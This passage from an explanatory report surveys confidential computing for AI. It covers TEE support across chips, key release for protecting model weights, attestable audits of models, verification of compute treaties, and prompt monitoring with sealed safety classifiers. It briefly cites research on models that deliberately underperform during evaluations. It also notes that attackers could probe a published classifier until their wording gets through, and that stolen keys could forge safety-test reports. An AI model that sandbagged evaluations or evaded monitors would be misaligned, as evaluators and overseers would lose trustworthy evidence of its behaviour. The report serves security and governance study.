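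Since September 2025, AWS (2025) has let customers attest the software on a virtual machine, including machines with AI chips and GPUs. The customer prepares a software image with a known fingerprint, and Amazon's security module reports whether the running machine matches it. This would show the hospital that the company had started the right program and left its own staff no way in. The hospital would still depend on Amazon's design, contract and auditors for protection against Amazon itself.

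### Intel and Huawei

Intel supplies the CPUs in many confidential GPU servers, including those Apple uses at Google, but it does not appear to have announced a TEE inside its own AI accelerators. A customer who wants Intel's technology to protect the whole job can run a small model on the CPU inside a TDX virtual machine, as Chrapek and colleagues did.

Huawei's Ascend chips are neural processing units (NPUs), accelerators built only for neural networks, and the best-known Chinese alternative to NVIDIA's GPUs. *Ascend-CC* (2024) describes a confidential computing design for NPUs that run generative AI. Like the GPU designs of 2018 to 2023, it is a research proposal, and there is no public sign that Huawei sells a chip that uses it.

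### Hardware that people own

The RTX PRO 6000 is the cheapest of NVIDIA's current GPUs that support attestation, and the only workstation card known to support confidential mode. Like NVIDIA's other confidential GPUs, it needs a host processor with a TEE, so an ordinary desktop computer is not enough. Most people are more likely to rent one. In 2026 Google Cloud offered confidential virtual machines with these cards in preview, and InfoQ describes them as an alternative to the expensive H100.

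NVIDIA also uses the Blackwell design in Jetson AGX Thor, a small computer for robots. In *Enabling NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) and TDISP on Jetson AGX Thor*, a post on NVIDIA's forum, a developer reported finding no instructions for turning on confidential mode on the device. This is weak evidence because it is a single forum question, and the developer had also mistaken TDISP for a way to protect the picture on a display. Still, a chip that shares a design with a confidential GPU does not necessarily offer confidential mode.

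Gaming GPUs have no TEE for neural networks, and cards newer than the RTX 4090 do not appear to have changed this. Such cards already use related technology, since confidential mode has its origins in film protection. The main obstacle is lack of demand. Film studios can refuse to supply films to hardware that doesn't protect them, but gamers have no reason to pay for a feature that restricts their own access. The maker would also have to encrypt the cards' exposed memory, and most desktop processors have no suitable TEE. NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to keep the feature for cards that sell for several times the price, though it hasn't said so.

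Phones and laptops increasingly contain NPUs, and some of these already protect neural networks for one narrow purpose. An iPhone runs the network that recognises its owner's face in a secure mode of its neural processor, but other companies' apps cannot run their own models in that mode. On laptops, AMD promotes the security features of its Ryzen PRO processors as protection for a company's PCs and data, without mentioning a TEE for the NPU.

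A data-centre TEE protects the customer who pays for it from the operator, whereas a protected NPU on a phone would mainly benefit app developers who want to hide their model weights from the phone's owner. The owner has unlimited time and physical access, and most TEE threat models exclude such an attacker. Phone makers would have to add hardware and open it to outside developers to solve a problem that developers have, and the protection would be imperfect. In 2024, Google engaged NCC Group to analyse what AI hardware in personal devices could mean for the security of AI companies, users and manufacturers (NCC Group, *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices*).

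Apple and Google keep their largest models in the data centre, so the weights never reach the phone. A company that wants its tumour-finding network to work offline must either use one of the partial protections that researchers have built for phones or accept that a determined user can copy the network.

### Availability in December 2026

| Chip | What is protected | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
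| NVIDIA H100, H200, B200, B300 | Code, data and weights, against the host | On sale and for rent | NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 | The same, on one GPU | On sale; Google Cloud preview in 2026 | InfoQ |
| Graphcore GC200 with security extensions | Code and data, without a CPU TEE | Prototype only | Vaswani and colleagues |
| Apple's chips in PCC | Users' requests, against Apple's staff | In use since 2024, for Apple's services | Apple |
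| Google TPUs, from Trillium | Users' requests, against Google's staff | In use since 2025, for Google's services | Google |
| AMD MI350 series | Firmware and device identity; wider protection unclear | On sale | AMD |
| AMD MI455X | Code and data, with optional encryption between GPUs | Launched in 2026; volume deployments expected by the end of the year | AMD |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | Customers' data, through the host system and not a TEE in the chip | For rent | AWS |
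| Intel accelerators | No TEE announced | Absent | None found |
| Huawei Ascend | Research design only | No product announced | *Ascend-CC* |
| NVIDIA gaming GPUs | No TEE for neural networks | Absent | Ge and colleagues, for the RTX 4090 |
| Phone and laptop NPUs | Makers' own functions, such as face recognition | No attested protection for outside developers' models | None found |

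## Protecting model weights and proving which computation ran (2024 to 2026)

Keeping a large model in the data centre stops phone owners from copying it, but the weights are still on servers that have to stay online. A thief who copied them would get the benefit of the whole training run and could use the model without the owner's safeguards or monitoring. In a report on securing model weights, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

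A TEE lets the owner keep the weights encrypted until a machine proves that it will handle them properly.

### Releasing the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a reference design. Pattern Labs is a security company, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. If the tumour-finding company used this design, it would work like this:

1. The company encrypts its weights on its own computers and copies them to cloud storage. It gives the decryption key to a key service, a program that releases keys only to requesters who satisfy a written policy.
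2. The cloud host starts a general-purpose loading program in a TEE. The program contains no secrets, since the host could read them.
3. The loading program generates a fresh key pair and obtains an attestation report that includes the public key.
4. The key service checks the report against its policy. If the report passes, the service encrypts the weights' key with that public key and sends it back.
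5. The loading program recovers the key, decrypts the weights inside the TEE and sends them to the GPU.

The host carries all these messages and can record them, but it never has the private key that would unlock the reply in step 4. The protection then depends heavily on who controls the key service:

| Where the key service runs | Who could still get the key | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | The provider, or anyone who takes over the company's administrator account and edits the policy | None, which makes it the most convenient choice |
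| The company's own machine | Anyone who breaks into that machine | Checking attestation reports correctly and securing a service that faces the internet |
| Inside the TEE | Only someone who breaks the TEE or its program | Keeping the key when the machine restarts, since some TEEs have no permanent storage |

Manifold Labs, which rents out computers owned by anonymous people, runs a version of this system with Intel. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* describes how each virtual machine has its own disk key, which the key service releases only after attestation. The service also ties each virtual machine to the owner's IP address, so a copy started elsewhere gets no key, but a virtual machine whose address changes for a legitimate reason becomes permanently unusable. Each machine repeats its attestation about every 72 minutes and gets no new work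 if it fails. This limits future exposure but can't recover weights that someone has already extracted.

### Which thieves it stops

Key release keeps the weights from a cloud administrator who reads the server's disk or memory with ordinary tools, and from a hacker who has taken over the host's operating system or hypervisor. Someone who steals the stored file gets only ciphertext, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the thief might keep it in case the key leaks or the encryption becomes breakable.

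Companies that run many servers usually manage them with Kubernetes, a program that starts and supervises applications across machines. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and act as its most privileged user. They therefore release keys only to the attested application, not the whole virtual machine, and disable the functions that would let an administrator copy the application's memory.

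Bugs in the serving code are harder to deal with. The program that decrypts the weights also reads requests from strangers, and a flaw in how it reads them could let an attacker run code inside the TEE. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists application vulnerabilities among the risks its design doesn't cover. Even after the bug is fixed, an attacker can start the old version, exploit the flaw and receive the key if the key service still accepts that version's fingerprint. The company has to remove the fingerprint from the key service's policy as soon as it finds the bug.

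An attacker could also tamper with the computer that builds the loading program, and the approved fingerprint would then belong to a malicious program. The main defence is a reproducible build, which lets anyone compile the published source code and get exactly the same file.

Finally, a thief can copy a model without breaking into the server, by asking it many questions and training a surrogate on the answers. A TEE does not prevent this, because the thief uses the model as any customer would. RAND recommends limiting the number of queries per account.

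RAND also recommends a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. At 10 MB a second, a 1 TB model would take about 28 hours to copy out, which gives the owner time to notice the theft. The limit helps even if the TEE fails, so it complements key release.

### What laboratories and advisers have done

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024) called for trusted computing on accelerators as the first of six security measures. OpenAI wanted GPUs that could prove they were genuine, keep weights encrypted until they reached the GPU, and have their own cryptographic identities, so that an owner could encrypt a model for particular chips. OpenAI called the technology nascent and its success "far from given".

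RAND published its report the same month, drawing on interviews with 32 experts and defining five security levels, from SL1 to SL5. Confidential computing first appears in SL4, which is meant to stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored hackers. The experts disagreed about much of what the top two levels need, but there was "overwhelming agreement" that confidential computing was a strategic next step. RAND judged that the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024, and treated it as only one measure among many, since SL4 requires four independent layers of security.

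Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (June 2025) described a system under development. Because some accelerators lacked full support for confidential computing, Anthropic put a small loading program in a separate virtual machine, and only this loader could decrypt the weights and prompts. The loader accepted only programs that Anthropic's build server had signed after several engineers reviewed them. The rest of the serving software could change often without affecting security.

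Anthropic said it would rely on its cloud providers for physical security and the hypervisor until the hardware improved. Its design therefore protected the weights much better from a hacker who had broken into Anthropic's own serving software than from the cloud provider. Anthropic said the work was at an early stage and made no promises about products.

Neither company appears to have announced since then that it serves its main models only from attested GPUs. An OpenAI job advertisement online in August 2026, *Hardware Platform Security Architect*, sought someone to align new hardware with the company's "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements", so the work was evidently continuing. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most leading laboratories were between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The laboratories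 don't publish their levels.

Deployment has moved faster where a model must leave its owner's premises. In 2025 NVIDIA announced that customers would be able to run Google's Gemini models in their own data centres on Blackwell GPUs, and credited confidential computing with making this possible. Elsie Jang (2025), a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, recommended the same protection to the US government for AI systems that American companies export.

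In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that specifies when and where someone else's machine may decrypt a model. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), OPAQUE ran this process on an H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers. But the public version's 91 tests use made-up certificates and skip the GPU's cryptographic checks, so passing them shows only that the code's logic works.

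The same month, the model developer Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, a service that gives each business customer its own copy of a model. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can read the customer's data. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* names Intel Trust Authority as the independent attestation service. Cohere plans to publish the full serving software so that auditors can confirm it keeps no copies of customer data. Until then, customers have to trust Cohere's description of what the attested program does.

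### Signing a test result

Attestation can also show which computation took place. Suppose a regulator wants to test the tumour-finding network on a secret set of scans. The company won't hand over its weights, and the regulator won't hand over the scans, because the company could train the network to pass. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test in a TEE that neither side controls:

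1. The TEE starts from a published program and generates a key pair. The company and the regulator's auditor both check its attestation report.
2. The company uploads its encrypted weights. The auditor uploads the encrypted test program and scans.
3. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, a walled-off area that stops hostile code in either upload from interfering with the rest of the program.
4. Only one combined score leaves the TEE, which gives the auditor's code little room to smuggle out the weights.
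5. The TEE signs a statement that links hashes of the model and the test to the score, and publishes it in a public log.

A hospital that later uses the network sends its scan to another TEE. This TEE hashes the weights that the company loads and stops if the hash differs from the one in the log. Otherwise, it returns the diagnosis with a signed statement that covers the model, the scan, the diagnosis and the test score. If a diagnosis turned out to be wrong, the hospital could prove which network had produced it.

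Schnabl and colleagues built this on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on a CPU. They tested Llama-3.1-8B with 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks and compared four setups. The first three compressed each model weight to 4 bits to save memory.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on general-knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 CPU cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
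| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| NVIDIA L40S GPU, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure matches the CPU without an enclave. Based on the table, the enclave cost 48 times as much as the GPU and was 110 times slower. Most of the difference comes from using a CPU. The enclave reduced speed by only 10%, though it doubled the cost because it needed a larger rented machine. Schnabl and colleagues expect a confidential GPU to reduce the overhead to about five times. That looks pessimistic given the losses others have measured on H100s and B200s.

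The compression is a more serious problem. The protocol lets a company test a compressed model and deploy the full one, with a signed statement that the compressed model was made from the full one. But the two can behave differently, as the gap between 51.4% and 58.9% suggests, so the compressed model's score is only approximate evidence about the full model. A confidential GPU could test the full version of a model this small, but not of one too large for its memory.

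A signed score also can't prove that the test was good or that the model performed as well as it could. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that deliberately underperform during evaluations.

The same approach can cover training, as in the certificates that Ge and colleagues proposed for training with differential privacy.

### Checking agreements between states

Some researchers want to use such statements to verify international agreements on AI. Governments could agree, for example, not to train models above a certain size, but each would suspect the others of cheating, and none would let foreign inspectors read its data. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes adding flexible hardware-enabled guarantees to AI chips, which would check compliance automatically without revealing the computation itself. The mechanisms would be open source, and their designers want them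 to resist tampering even by states. These mechanisms would need new hardware, whereas confidential virtual machines and GPUs are already on sale.

Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, examines how far these existing products could support such monitoring. The work was part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for limits on AI development. In the monitoring scheme the paper considers, each data centre declares its jobs, and inspectors check that the declarations are accurate and complete and that the jobs follow the rules.

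Attestation helps with accuracy and rule-following, because an inspector can confirm that a particular virtual machine is running an approved program. It doesn't show that all computation is accounted for, because the host can start a second virtual machine that runs something forbidden, and the first one can't detect it.

Even a small gap would matter. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations a second, and its owner hides 1% of that capacity. The hidden part performs 10^17 operations a second. It would reach 10^24 operations, a limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, in

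10^24 / 10^17 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

Gloria Z suggests several ways to narrow the gap. Inspectors could measure the building's electricity use and network traffic, which differ between training and inference. They could rerun randomly chosen jobs and compare the results. They could also require a GPU to finish a calculation using the declared weights within a time limit it could meet only if those weights were already in its memory. Researchers have tried some of these methods with small models, but not at the scale of the largest ones.

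### What a forged report would do

All these proofs depend on the signing key staying secret. Someone who stole an Intel key, as Chuang and colleagues did in TEE.fail, could sign a statement that a model had passed a safety test that was never run, or that a data centre was doing permitted work when it was in fact training a forbidden model.

If a forged report tricks a hospital into sending its scans to the wrong machine, the loss of secrecy is limited to those scans. When signed statements are used as proof, a leaked key also undermines the honest ones, because nobody can tell them from forgeries. A public log helps with statements published before the leak, but only if people know when the leak happened.

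Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that a forger would need to break all of them. This makes the score more trustworthy but the weights less safe, because a flaw in any one TEE could expose them. The approach therefore suits models whose weights are already public, but not valuable secret models.

Agreements between states are the hardest case because the state under inspection owns the machines and can open them whenever it likes, and most TEE threat models exclude physical attacks of this kind. That state might also have influence over the chip manufacturer, which creates or certifies the keys. Gloria Z thinks that relying only on manufacturers from one country would probably be unacceptable, and that the biggest problem is the lack of any way to audit the hardware. I would put more weight on physical access, since a state that wants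 to cheat would still have the chips even if their design were open.

### Monitoring prompts that nobody can read

AI companies check users' prompts for misuse, such as attempts to build weapons or break into computers, which they can't do if they can't read them. Meanwhile, customers are asking for more secrecy. *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* (Haslam, 2026) describes large companies limiting their use of advanced models out of concern for their intellectual property.

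The proposed solution is to run the monitor inside the TEE. A safety classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise dangerous requests, reads each prompt there, and the serving program refuses to answer any prompt it flags. The attestation report also covers the classifier, so a regulator could confirm that it is running without seeing any prompts. Anthropic has suggested it might require a classifier's signature before its loading program runs the model. Gloria Z suggests sending suspicious prompts to a second protected system that determines how to handle them.

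*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post from about December 2025, quotes OpenAI's plan, in which automated systems would detect problems and only serious misuse and critical risks "may ever be escalated" to a small team of human reviewers. The post argues that this limit is unlikely to last, because a company that can see some messages could later widen the criteria. It proposes that the TEE publish verifiable figures on how often messages leave it.

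Such figures could be large even without bad intentions. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and its classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. Reviewers would receive about 100,000 harmless conversations a day, and at most 1% of what they read would be dangerous. A stricter threshold for flagging would protect more people's privacy but miss more dangerous conversations.

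The classifier's mistakes are also harder to correct. Developers normally improve a classifier by studying the misuse it failed to catch, but in a sealed system they never see those cases. Publishing the classifier would let users check what it flags, but also let attackers test wording on their own computers until they found some that got through.

Attestation has to cover the classifier's settings as well as its code. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service in which the security firm Trail of Bits emphasised settings missing from the measurement as a source of vulnerabilities. If the measurement left out a setting that switched the classifier off, the attestation report would look the same whether the classifier was on or off.

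Some misuse is visible only across many requests, and the relays in Apple's and Google's services make it hard for the operator to link one person's requests to each other. The relays also weaken RAND's defence against copying a model through queries, which depends on counting each account's use. A service could issue each customer a fixed number of anonymous tokens and require one per request. This would cap each customer's use without revealing who asked what, but it wouldn't reveal that a hundred customers were working together.
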